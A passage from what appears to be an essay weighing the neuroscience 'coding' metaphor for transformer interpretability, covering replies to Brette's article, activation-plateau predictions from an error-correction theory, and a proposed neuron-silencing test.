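The first objection applies to language models with little change. For example, a contrastive "gender" direction may reflect other properties in other kinds of text. The second applies in part. A researcher can label a direction "French", but its meaning within the network consists entirely of what later layers do with it. The third is weaker here because information passes through a transformer's layers in a fixed order for each token. This makes it easier to say which layers could be senders and which receivers, although each layer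 also changes what it passes on.

Brette's article appeared with many replies. Barack and Jaegle, in *Codes, functions, and causes*, argue that he misrepresents the causal claims in coding explanations. In their view, dividing a system into parts and asking what each contributes is a legitimate and essential way to model the brain. Santoro and colleagues, in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, are closer to Brette, arguing that the metaphor is not a sufficient guide for building systems that learn to achieve goals in a complex, changing environment.

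The best argument for applying the channel picture to transformers is that it leads to predictions that experiments can contradict. The theory of error correction correctly predicted activation plateaus and an exponent q above 2, but wrongly predicted plateaus around artificial activations built from autoencoder features. A general claim that networks are robust would hardly have led anyone to compare single directions with mixtures.

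Plateaus are weaker evidence for the code reading because other explanations predict them too. The networks that detect four consecutive 1s would allow a sharper test, because their codes are already known. An experimenter could silence the roughly 13 neurons in one code, one after another. If the network only adds up their contributions, its internal evidence for the corresponding run of 1s should shrink with each neuron silenced. If it decodes, that evidence should stay almost unchanged until too few neurons are left, and then collapse.
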